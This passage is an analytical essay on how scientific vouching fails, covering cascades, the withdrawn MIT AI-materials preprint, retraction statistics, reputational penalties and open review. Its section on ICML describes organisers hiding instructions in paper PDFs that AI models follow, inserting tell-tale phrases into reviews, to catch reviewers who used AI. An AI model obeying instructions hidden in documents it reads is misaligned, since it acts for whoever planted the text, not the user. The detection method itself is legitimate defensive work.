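People can check less carefully without meaning to when someone else has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was right through the first three rounds and then missed five defects in the fourth. The students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found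 4.2. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high, so the students with the robot apparently looked at the same places with less attention. A good first check can still be worth having even when it makes the second less attentive. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly, and if the students accepted those marks, robot and student together missed fewer than two on average.

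None of these participants had a reputation at stake, and the students earned course credits. Referees might behave better if they know the editor personally, or worse if they have twelve manuscripts waiting.

### Copying earlier verdicts

Vouchers can also follow earlier vouchers' decisions without being lazy. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described an "informational cascade", in which people face the same decision in turn. Each person has a private impression that is probably right, and can see what earlier people decided but not what they knew.

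Suppose that half of all claims are bad and that each reader's impression is right 70% of the time. The first reader follows their own impression. The second does the same if their impression agrees with the first verdict, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both approve the claim but the third reader's impression is that it's bad, the third should still approve, because the first approval cancels out their doubt and the second is still some evidence that the claim is good. The third reader's approval gives the fourth no new information, because the third would have approved whatever their own impression was. The fourth and all later readers are therefore in the same position as the third.

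With these figures, about a quarter of bad claims end up with general approval, however many readers are in line. One reader alone would approve 30%, so hundreds of extra readers reduce the error only slightly. If a hundred readers wrote down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong. A cascade may also rest on the opinions of only two people, so one newcomer with better evidence can reverse it.

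A list of approvals can contain fewer checks than it seems to because of either a cascade or slackening, and the list alone doesn't show which. The two need different remedies. Individual feedback makes a lazy checker work harder, but it doesn't help a reader who is already making the best use of earlier verdicts. That reader has to judge the claim before seeing those verdicts, or get evidence that the earlier readers lacked.

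### The preprint on AI and materials discovery

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Aidan Toner-Rodgers, 2024) was posted on arXiv in November 2024. The paper, which was about AI rather than written by it, gathered an unusually strong set of vouchers within weeks and lost them all within six months. It reported on 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American firm. The firm had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing new materials in three waves, with teams randomly assigned to each. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists gained most and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

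Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thanked 21 people by name on the paper's first page, along with the participants in two seminars. People thanked in this way have not agreed to answer for the paper as co-authors would, although the list can look like a record of scrutiny.

Two of them went further in public. Daron Acemoglu had just won the Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor is a leading economist of work and technology. In *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, a Wall Street Journal article, Lahart (2024) quoted Acemoglu calling the research "fantastic" and Autor saying he was "floored". Toner-Rodgers had pitched the idea to Autor, and Acemoglu had attended the first presentation in June 2024, according to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, published in the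 same newspaper in November 2025. The two economists' praise therefore counted for more than a stranger's. They were also praising a paper that contradicted their published views, since Acemoglu doubted that AI would do much for productivity and Autor hoped it would narrow inequality.

The paper had begun to gather support before the newspaper printed that praise. In November 2024, attendees at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar received it well and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Nature highlighted it some weeks later. No journal had yet published the paper, so the people vouching for it had no completed peer review to rely on. They had the text, the author's account of it and the standing of the economists it thanked. Additional readers with the same information add little protection if the weakness is in the data.

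The first known doubts came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had run machine-learning teams at Amazon. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu with questions about the paper's integrity. Dugan and Lahart report that the tool seemed to him too good for the date when the firm was supposed to have introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. Elkan could ask these questions without the data because he knew the industry and the state of the technology, which economists might not.

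Others in the chain went on vouching after his email. On 10 January, *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), a short item on the website of MIT's own school of humanities and social sciences, publicised the two professors' praise, relying on the newspaper article. MIT began a confidential internal review in early February. Almost three months later, Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) presented the results as established. It also quoted a protein engineer and a computer scientist on what the findings suggested, which made the results sound better supported, although neither was vouching for the data.

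MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), released on 16 May, said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. MIT has not explained publicly what was wrong, because privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. In the same release, Acemoglu and Autor said that they had developed concerns over time and taken them to the university, and that nobody should rely on the findings. They spoke out because the paper was influencing discussion even though no refereed journal had published it. MIT also contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics, where the paper had been submitted, and asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn, since the author had not requested this himself as MIT had told him to. arXiv withdrew the paper four days later.

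The losses were very uneven. The author is no longer at MIT. MIT announced no penalty for either professor. They mainly suffered the embarrassment of seeing their praise quoted beside the retreat, partly offset by the fact that they had brought the matter to the university. Quanta left its article up, added an editor's note and put an asterisk beside every mention of the study. The Wall Street Journal spent months reconstructing what had happened, in an account co-written by the reporter of the original story.

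One failure cannot show how often such chains fail, because the cases where a chain stops a bad paper go unreported. It is also unclear whether any of the vouchers checked less carefully because others had looked, or whether they reasonably trusted the approval of two eminent colleagues. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have since discussed raising the standards for students' papers, including scrutiny of the raw data. That scrutiny would check the part of the evidence that MIT disowned, and it could help even if every later voucher copied the first.

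## How often and how fast bad papers are exposed

Charles Elkan's doubts about the materials preprint reached MIT within two months, partly because the paper was already famous. Most bad papers never attract a reader like him. The examples so far use an exposure rate of one bad claim in five. Retractions are the best evidence on the actual rate because each one leaves a dated public record.

### The Retraction Watch Database

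Retraction Watch, a news site, has reported on withdrawn research since 2010 and launched its database in 2015. Crossref, the organisation through which publishers register permanent identifiers for papers, bought the database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's guide to the data, *Retraction Watch*, the site's staff update the records every working day. They search scholarly databases, publishers' websites and the wider web, and take reports from readers.

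Staff have to collect retractions this way because publishers often fail to register them. Science Editor (2024) reported that publishers had registered just under 14,000 retractions with Crossref by September 2023, when the Retraction Watch Database held 43,000.

By May 2026 the database had more than 64,000 entries, according to Retraction Watch. Some of these are corrections, reinstated papers or expressions of concern (a journal's warnings that a paper is under suspicion), as Bradford notes in *Rising Retraction Rates*. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that such entries made up 6.5% of the records for ten large publishers. If that share holds across the whole database, it contains about 60,000 retractions.

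The database misses papers that publishers remove without a public notice. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes computer science research, keeps removed works in a "dark archive" that outsiders cannot inspect. Many notices also give no cause. Of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, an engineering society that publishes conference papers, 9,526 are tagged as having limited or no information.

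Another database, RetractBASE, has more than 130,000 records, but the two totals aren't comparable. RetractBASE counts a retracted paper and its notice separately and also includes withdrawals.

### Mass withdrawals and the background rate

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Much of that total came from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley had bought. Investigators found that paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or places on author lists, had exploited its journals on a large scale. Oppenlaender counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions, or about one in 31 of its papers. Hindawi accounts for a quarter of the 46,087 retractions at the ten publishers he studied.

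| Publisher | Retractions, 1997 to early 2026 | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320 | 480 days |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 days |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 days |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 days |

Three of the ten publishers (Hindawi, IEEE and the smaller IOS Press) account for half of the retractions. The other seven have retracted about 6 papers in every 10,000. Even this rate includes some mass withdrawals. ACM, for example, made 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences.

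Annual retraction totals since 2023 have also depended on a few journals. RetractBASE lists 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024, though late entries may narrow the gap. Two journals, Elsevier's Heliyon and Wiley's International Wound Journal, issued about 16% of that year's notices. Heliyon went from 24 retractions in 2024 to 620 in 2025, probably because its publisher had begun looking for bad papers rather than because its papers had become so much worse in a year.

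Differences between publishers' retraction rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Oppenlaender told Retraction Watch, in *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), that they reflect "different editorial cultures and detection strategies" as well as different levels of misconduct. Elsevier's low retraction rate could mean that it publishes fewer bad papers or that it finds fewer of them.

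Mass withdrawals also show that exposures are correlated. When an investigator identifies a corrupt editor or a paper mill's template, hundreds of papers can be retracted together. A publisher may therefore have almost no retractions for years and then thousands.

### Following papers from the year of publication

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) groups papers by the year they were published and counts how many in each group were later retracted. This avoids mixing papers of very different ages, as counts by year of retraction do. The data come from an October 2025 snapshot of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It listed over 107 million journal and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000, or 3 in 10,000.

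The retraction rate is much higher for recent papers, at 12 in 10,000 for those published in 2021. Venturini and colleagues tested whether a paper's risk of retraction had stayed constant over the thirty years, risen by a fixed amount each year, or risen by a fixed percentage. The fixed-percentage model fitted by far the best, with the risk doubling every 5.6 years. The calculation adjusts for the number of papers published, so growth in the literature cannot explain the rise.

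The risk of retraction doubled every 2.8 years in computer science and every 10.8 years in medicine. Computer science papers from 2021 had about 4.5 times the overall retraction rate, although the catalogue's uneven coverage of conference papers may inflate that figure. Retraction rates at 18 of the 20 largest publishers best fitted a model of steady percentage growth, while the other two, both medical publishers, had roughly constant rates. Two or three publishers account for half of all retractions of 2021 papers.

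Papers seem to be retracted much sooner after publication than they used to be. The median time to retraction was about 21 years for papers from 1992 and about two years for papers from the last decade of the study. Venturini and colleagues take this as a sign of faster detection, which would mean that better policing explains at least part of the rise in retractions.

However, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. A 2021 paper had been out for only about four years when the data ended, so any retraction it had received must have been quick. An earlier study, which Palmer describes in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, had the same problem. It found that the average delay fell from 50 months before 2002 to 24 months afterwards, but its authors warned that recent bad papers might not have been recognised yet.

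For 1992 papers that were retracted, the median delay was 21 years, so about half of the retractions came in 2013 or later. By then, readers had gained online access, software for comparing images and text, and websites for reporting problems.

### Short delays and very long ones

Other estimates of the delay are somewhat longer than two years. New Zealand Doctor's *Killing the 'zombie papers'* cites a study of 25,480 retracted articles published between 1923 and 2023, which found an average delay of 1,045 days, or nearly three years.

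The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) summarises an analysis by Joëts and Mignon of what affects the delay before retraction. Journals generally retract papers in biomedicine and the life sciences faster than papers in the social sciences and humanities. Predatory journals, which charge authors and do little or no quality control, retract papers sooner than reputable journals do. Joëts and Mignon suggest that outsiders can spot the flaws in predatory journals' papers more easily. If so, a false paper that looks professional and appears in a good journal has the best chance of lasting.

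In December 2026 the American Economic Review, a leading economics journal, retracted a 2019 paper about a work programme in post-war Italy. Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that the evidence included typefaces too modern for documents supposedly produced in the mid-twentieth century. It took a font expert to spot this, and an economics journal would be unlikely to ask one to referee.

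Retractions of old papers were rising in 2026, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). In May an Elsevier journal removed two 42-year-old papers on caesium as a cancer treatment. Journals were also still retracting work by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt more than a decade after his misconduct became public, and his total had reached 240, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*. Each such case raises the exposure rate for older papers, so even the figures for the 1990s are not final.

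Part of the delay comes after someone has found the problem. A journal in the BMJ Group retracted a paper on stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, nine years after a journalist raised concerns. Clarivate, which runs a major index of journals, put the Taylor & Francis journal Bioengineered on hold in 2024 and removed it from the index in May 2025. *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the journal was still retracting papers in October 2026, when it withdrew 119. The journal that vouched for a paper often controls this part of the delay, because it also decides when to retract the paper.

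### Organised fraud and the editors who let it in

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, collected 32,786 papers that specialists suspected of coming from paper mills. The signs included text or images shared across supposedly unrelated papers, and "tortured phrases", the odd wording left when software paraphrases copied text to hide plagiarism. The number of suspected papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all papers. At those rates, the number of suspected papers quadruples in three years, while the number of retracted papers less than doubles.

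Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a catalogue entry. Based on current trends, the researchers expect that only about 25% of suspected paper mill products will ever be retracted. Journals had also retracted 34.1% of a separate set of 2,213 papers that readers had flagged for sharing images. Both sets include only papers that had already drawn suspicion, so the chance that a paper mill's product is both noticed and retracted must be lower.

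Researchers estimated that paper mills may have produced 100 times as many papers as the researchers had identified, according to Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times. If that is right, the 8,589 retractions cover about 0.3% of all paper-mill papers, a far lower share than among the identified papers.

Richardson and colleagues also examined who had accepted the papers. PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, names the editor who handled each article, so they could look for editors who had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or criticised on PubPeer, than chance would explain. PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers. The researchers flagged 45 of the journal's 18,329 editors, most of them by this test and some because other flagged editors often handled their papers. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, which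 implies that about 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

The gap exists partly because the researchers picked many of these editors for their high number of retractions. The stronger evidence of collusion is that one group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal later retracted more than half of the papers they had accepted. These editors were working with the people they were supposed to check, so a referee's careful report might have made no difference.

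The researchers could do this because PLOS names its editors, as Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025). She said the problem affected the whole industry. Few journals publish editors' names, and hardly any name their referees. At most journals, editors and referees are therefore almost never exposed, even when the journal retracts the paper.

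### AI-generated content

RetractBASE reports that retractions citing computer-generated content grew by 210% in 2025, although fake peer review, manipulated data and plagiarism remain far more common reasons. The count is probably too low. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, a blog post from the publisher MDPI, explains that a paper may contain AI-written text, manipulated citations and a rigged review, and whoever classifies it has to choose the most serious fault, in this case the review. Publishers also write vague notices to avoid legal claims.

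References to papers that don't exist are a more direct sign of unchecked AI text. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one of every 458 from 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, according to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). That is 36 papers in 10,000, three times the share of 2021 papers that journals have retracted for any reason. A paper with an invented reference may still have sound results, but nobody can have read its reference list carefully before publication.

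Nobody knows yet how long AI-generated papers typically last before they are exposed. Topaz's team dates the sharpest increase in invented references to mid-2024, so most of the affected papers have been out for less time than a retraction usually takes. The cases exposed so far were the easy ones to detect. The New England Journal of Medicine published a clinical photograph in April 2026 and retracted it within months, after the authors admitted altering it with AI. Readers can find errors in mathematical proofs even faster, because they need only the text, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. Readers have much less evidence of a problem when a paper presents a plausible analysis of invented data.

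Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that AI is worsening a problem that pressure to publish and paper mills had already started. Automated checks can catch some faults with little effort. For example, a program can look up every reference in a paper. The exposure rate may therefore rise for careless AI papers while it falls for competent false ones.

### Why retractions are a poor gauge of error

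Retractions increase as papers are checked more closely. Oransky compares this to the rise in cancer diagnoses when more people are screened. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) also attributes the growth partly to software that detects plagiarism, duplicated images and paper-mill products. A country or publisher may therefore have few retractions because it isn't looking for bad papers.

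Papers are also retracted for very different reasons. Bradford reports that misconduct accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026. The rest include honest mistakes, and it is good when researchers report their own errors. Some retracted papers may even have correct results, for example when authors copied text or faked the peer review of a sound experiment.

Papers can be exposed without being retracted. By early 2024 PubPeer had comments on about 105,000 papers, most of them pointing out possible problems, while the Retraction Watch Database had about 47,000 retraction records. Specialists may also quietly stop trusting a paper. Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter, told Bradford that the community "just moves on from bad studies" and that an editorial note would serve better than a retraction. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates fraud in cancer research, responded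 to this kind of view by saying that without flags all of the literature looks clean. Her point matters most for readers outside a field, who don't hear its gossip and have to rely on the journal's name.

### The range of exposure rates

The exposure rate is the number of bad papers exposed divided by the number that exist. Estimates of how many exist differ enormously, partly because they count different things. Pooled surveys suggest that 2 to 3% of scientists admit to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but that is a share of scientists, not papers. Some may have done it only once in a long career, and others will not have admitted it. A study of more than 20,000 biomedical articles published between 1995 and 2014, cited by Richardson and colleagues, found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8%, and at least half of those looked deliberate.

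*Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post from the University of Regensburg, estimates that anywhere from 40% to over 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. Oransky and Byrne think journals should retract more papers, but that flawed ones would still be a small minority. Both views can be right, because an honest, well-run study can give a result that later turns out to be wrong, which a referee could not have caught by checking more carefully.

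Dividing the retraction rate for 2021 papers, 0.12%, by each estimate gives a rough exposure rate.

| What counts as a bad paper | Estimated share of papers | Implied exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images that look deliberately duplicated | 1.9% | 6% |
| Any inappropriate image duplication | 3.8% | 3% |
| Unreliable results, low estimate | 40% | 0.3% |
| Unreliable results, high estimate | 80% | 0.15% |

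Counting every retraction as a case of the fault in question makes these rates too high, but they will rise as journals retract more 2021 papers. The shares also come from other fields and periods. Counting PubPeer criticism as exposure might double or triple the rates. Even so, the evidence points to an exposure rate of a few per cent for fraud and well under 1% for unreliable results in general. The rate reaches a quarter or a third only among papers that somebody already suspects. The one in five used in the earlier examples is therefore too high for an ordinary paper, though it may suit a very prominent one.

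The dispute over how many papers are bad has limited bearing on whether a voucher should check, because the checking condition depends on the share of claims that are both bad and exposed, which the retraction rate measures directly. The earlier examples set this share at 2%, so a reputation had to be worth 50 times the cost of a check. At 0.12%, it has to be worth more than 800 times that cost. The delay before exposure matters much less, since at 5% interest a loss three years away still counts for 86% of its value.

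## Who loses when a paper is retracted

The earlier examples mostly assumed that a single exposed error destroys the entire reputation of whoever vouched for the work. Studies of retractions have found that authors usually lose far less than that. There is much less evidence on referees, editors and universities, and some of them seem to lose nothing.

### Lost citations to earlier work

One way to measure lost trust is to track citations to the papers an author published before the retracted one. Those papers haven't changed, so if other scientists cite them less after the retraction, they probably trust the author less.

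*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) covers 667 retracted papers and their 1,737 authors, leaving out anyone with more than one retraction. These authors had about 26 earlier papers each. The study compares citations to those earlier papers with citations to papers from the same field and year whose citations had followed the same path until the retraction.

When somebody other than the authors had reported the problem, the authors' earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers. The gap grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% from the fifth year on. Each earlier paper lost only about a tenth of a citation a year, but across 26 papers that adds up to 2.4, close to the 2.9 a year that the retracted paper itself lost.

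An analysis cited in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* put the loss somewhat higher, at 10% on average and 20% after misconduct.

Losses of this size do little to justify checking. If a retraction removes a tenth of a reputation instead of all of it, the reputation has to be worth more than 8,000 times the cost of a check for the check to be worthwhile, up from the earlier estimate of 800. Citations are only part of a reputation, though, and an author can also lose a job or a grant after a retraction. An author who knows that a paper is shaky also faces a higher-than-average risk of retraction.

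### Which co-author gets the blame

Most papers have several authors, and outsiders often can't tell which of them caused a retraction. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 276 retracted team papers with 732 authors. They chose cases in which the authors had not reported the error themselves and had no other retractions, so readers had to guess whom to blame.

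After a retraction, citations to the earlier work of an author of average standing fell by 10.8%. Eminent authors, defined as the top tenth by h-index, lost little or nothing. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Ordinary authors lost the most when they had an eminent co-author. Their losses were smaller when the team included complete newcomers, and a team made up entirely of newcomers would have offset 88% of the loss.

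Jin and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how readers revise their beliefs. Readers are already confident that a famous scientist does good work, so one bad paper barely changes their opinion, and they suspect the coauthors they know less about instead. If a journal retracted Marta Lind's vitamin trial without saying why, and her pharmacologist were a famous professor, readers would probably suspect Lind or the statistician. That guess may be reasonable given what they know, but it can still be wrong.

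Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found that eminent scientists suffer especially harsh penalties when a retraction involves fraud or misconduct. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the different questions the two studies addressed. Azoulay and his co-authors compared one retraction with another, mostly followed the principal investigator, and included single-author papers and authors with several retractions, cases in which the culprit is usually obvious. Fame therefore seems to protect a scientist when responsibility is unclear and to increase the penalty when it is clear.

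One retraction rarely ends an eminent career. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* lists 2,186 scientists in the United States who were among the most cited in a recent single year despite having a retraction. They made up 3.1% of the American scientists on that list, and the share was 2.8% on the list based on whole careers. Authors with many retractions do worse. Several rank among the most cited over their careers, but only a minority of those still do so for the latest year.

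AI-generated research could make blame harder to assign. If a model chose the statistical test and wrote the code, several co-authors can each say they thought someone else had checked them. A famous professor's name adds the most credibility to such a paper, but Jin and colleagues' evidence suggests that the professor's reputation is the least likely to suffer if the paper is retracted.

### Leaving research

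Some authors stop publishing. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, linked 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 to the careers of their 14,579 authors. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before.

That figure overstates the effect of retraction. It leaves out everyone who was still publishing in 2020. Also, many students leave research after one or two papers anyway, and if a journal quickly retracts one of those papers, they count as having left around the time of the retraction.

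To deal with this, the researchers matched 2,743 of the authors with people who had no retraction but had the same gender, discipline and rank of institution, and similar numbers of papers and collaborators. The authors with a retraction still left earlier. The gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online, but 64% of the retracted papers received none.

Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely to leave than established ones. Departures were also more common after retractions for misconduct or plagiarism than after retractions for mistakes. For a doctoral student, a retraction can therefore come close to the total loss assumed in the earlier examples.

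Memon and colleagues found that authors who continued to publish after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than comparable authors without a retraction. However, the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. The researchers found no such difference for authors whose papers were retracted for honest mistakes, although that group was small.

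None of this separates guilty authors from innocent ones. The retracted papers in Jin and colleagues' sample had 5.9 authors on average, and most of those people probably did not cause the problem, but ordinary authors still lost citations as a group. It is less clear whether the damage reaches colleagues who had no part in the retracted paper. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found no loss of citations among scholars who had written other papers with the retracted authors, but Memon and colleagues cite earlier research that did find one.

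### Referees, and what signing a report would change

Because usually only the editor knows who refereed a retracted paper, nobody can study referees' careers the way Lu and colleagues studied authors'.

In November 2025 a fault in OpenReview, the website that many AI conferences use for peer review, briefly revealed which anonymous referees had reviewed which papers at ICLR, ICML and other conferences. Some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. A referee who signs a report risks some public standing if the paper turns out to be bad, but signing also gives referees a reason to go easy on authors who could later review their grant applications.

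The best recent evidence is indirect, because it concerns visible authors rather than visible referees. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, which hides authors' names from referees. Many submissions had been posted as preprints before review began, so a referee could find out who wrote them. The study compared these with submissions that had no public version until after the decisions.

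Papers by authors at more prestigious institutions scored higher in both groups, but the advantage was larger when referees could find the names. The extra advantage, from the least to the most prestigious institutions, was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers used only the first author's institution, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even so, the effect was largest for borderline papers, where a small change in score can decide the outcome. An open system therefore shifts some places from lesser-known authors to famous ones.

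Authors who post preprints early may differ from others in ways the comparison misses. The researchers therefore also had five AI models review 600 of the papers, changing only the description of the author. Four of the models gave a famous author 0.2 to 0.6 points more than an obscure one for the same manuscript. AI reviewers may not behave like human ones, but the quality of the paper could not explain this gap.

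If referees already favour authors they recognise, they would probably do so more if they had to sign their reports. Signing could then make them more careful to catch errors but less willing to point them out in a powerful colleague's work.

A journal can also publish the reports without the referees' names, so that readers can see how thorough the checking was. The biology journal eLife publishes every manuscript that its editors send out for review, along with the reports and an editor's assessment of the evidence. This policy put eLife's own standing at risk. Clarivate responded by re-evaluating the journal's place in its index, Web of Science, according to Library Learning Space. Clarivate objected that eLife no longer accepts or rejects papers on the basis of the reports. eLife's executive director called this "a real overreach".

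### ICML's penalty for referees

Conference organisers know who their referees are, so they can punish them without naming them in public. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, requires every paper to have a designated author who will review other people's submissions. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who neglect that work, which includes handing in poor reviews, can lose all their own submissions, however good these are.

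In March 2026 ICML applied this to referees who had broken a ban on AI use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference had two sets of rules, one banning AI in reviewing and the other allowing limited help. No referee who strongly preferred the permissive rules had to work under the ban.

The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF where an AI model would read it but a human would not notice it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

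ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 referees, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each one. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author named as reviewer had broken the ban. Those papers belonged to 398 of the referees. The other 108 had no such paper to reject, but they lost their flagged reviews, and those caught in more than half of their reviews were removed as referees.

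A referee who pasted the PDF into a model and copied out the answer was far more likely to be caught than a fraudulent paper, for which the estimated rate is a few per cent. The organisers admit that anyone who knew about the detection method could easily get around it, and it had been public for most of the review period, so they probably caught only the most careless referees.

Some people who could not have prevented the offence also lost papers, possibly good ones, including co-authors who had never seen the referee's reports. The organisers said that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, so a thoughtful report written with AI help counted against its writer but a lazy one written by hand did not.

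### Penalties for careless authors

ICLR's 2026 penalties also target authors. The conference rejects papers without review if the authors used a language model extensively without disclosing it, and it holds authors and referees responsible for whatever the model produces. arXiv's year-long suspension for unchecked AI output goes further because it also affects an author's later papers.

A suspension hurts people who post many papers the most, and they also have the least time to check each one. ICLR's penalty removes one paper from an author who may have dozens. In the earlier calculations, a voucher with a fixed reputation to lose stopped checking once it backed too many claims. A penalty that grows with an author's output, as a suspension does, makes this less likely. Both penalties also fall on the person who could most easily have caught the fault by reading the manuscript.

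### Editors and journals

Editors seldom pay for the papers they accept, because few journals name the editor who handled each one.

In two cases from late 2026, editors lost papers they had written themselves, and their decisions about other people's manuscripts were not the reason. Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026) describes an Elsevier journal that withdrew four papers by its former editor-in-chief and nine others over suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in one of its education journals after the journal's editors could not explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

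A journal's heaviest loss is removal from Web of Science. It then has no impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite its recent papers, which many universities use to judge where their staff publish. Times Higher Education noted that citations in delisted journals also stop counting towards a scholar's h-index in Web of Science, so researchers may avoid those journals. Publishers lose money too. Wiley lost $9 million after pausing Hindawi's special issues for three months.

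In 2021 the editors of Bioengineered, a Taylor & Francis journal, noticed a jump in submissions and several requests to change author lists, both typical signs of a paper mill. They opened an investigation, started asking for raw data, and vetted referees more strictly.

Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) reports that the journal had retracted 86 papers by May 2025. That March, a team led by René Aquarius of Radboud University found that the new checks seemed to have slowed the flow of fake papers. But hundreds of older papers with questionable images still carried no warning.

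Clarivate normally decides within about six weeks whether to drop a journal it has put on hold. It gave Bioengineered a year, then removed it in an update that April, four years after the editors first noticed the problem. In July 2025 the publisher stopped accepting submissions so staff could concentrate on the investigation, which by then covered more than 1,000 articles. The journal was still investigating in October 2026, when it retracted the 119 papers mentioned earlier.

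The publisher lost submissions, and people who had published sound work now had it in a discredited journal. The referees who had recommended the fake papers remained anonymous.

Clarivate can shorten its two-year ban on a delisted journal if the publisher corrects the record promptly. Correcting the record can also help a journal that is on hold. Clarivate put Elsevier's Heliyon on hold in September 2024 and lifted the hold after an internal audit had led to more than 1,000 retractions, corrections and expressions of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Clarivate also indexed the papers Heliyon had published during the hold.

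Other journals have acted mainly after outsiders pressured them. Science of the Total Environment, also published by Elsevier, was delisted in November 2025 and retracted 165 papers in 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*, 2026). Many of the notices cited editors' conflicts of interest.

In April 2025, the scientific sleuth Mu Yang sent Elsevier a list of 80 suspect papers in Ceramics International. According to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026), the journal began retracting papers 15 months later and had retracted 56 by late August 2026. A journal that delays retractions keeps its good reputation for longer, while others do its checking.

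The most prestigious journals show little sign of lasting harm. Lu and colleagues found that Nature, Science and PNAS retracted papers at 9.6 times the background rate between 2000 and 2009, and researchers still compete to publish in all three. Their high rate may partly reflect closer scrutiny. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that Clarivate's 2025 decision to stop counting citations to retracted papers affected 1% of journals, none of which lost its impact factor.

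Indexes can also act against well-known journals. Clarivate has removed Chemosphere, which Chemistry World called high-profile in *High profile chemistry journal removed from Web of Science index*. In October 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the US National Library of Medicine had put Scientific Reports, a very large Springer Nature journal, on hold in PubMed, its database of medical research. In these cases the damage came from an index's decision, not from readers losing trust in the journals on their own.

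### Universities and funders

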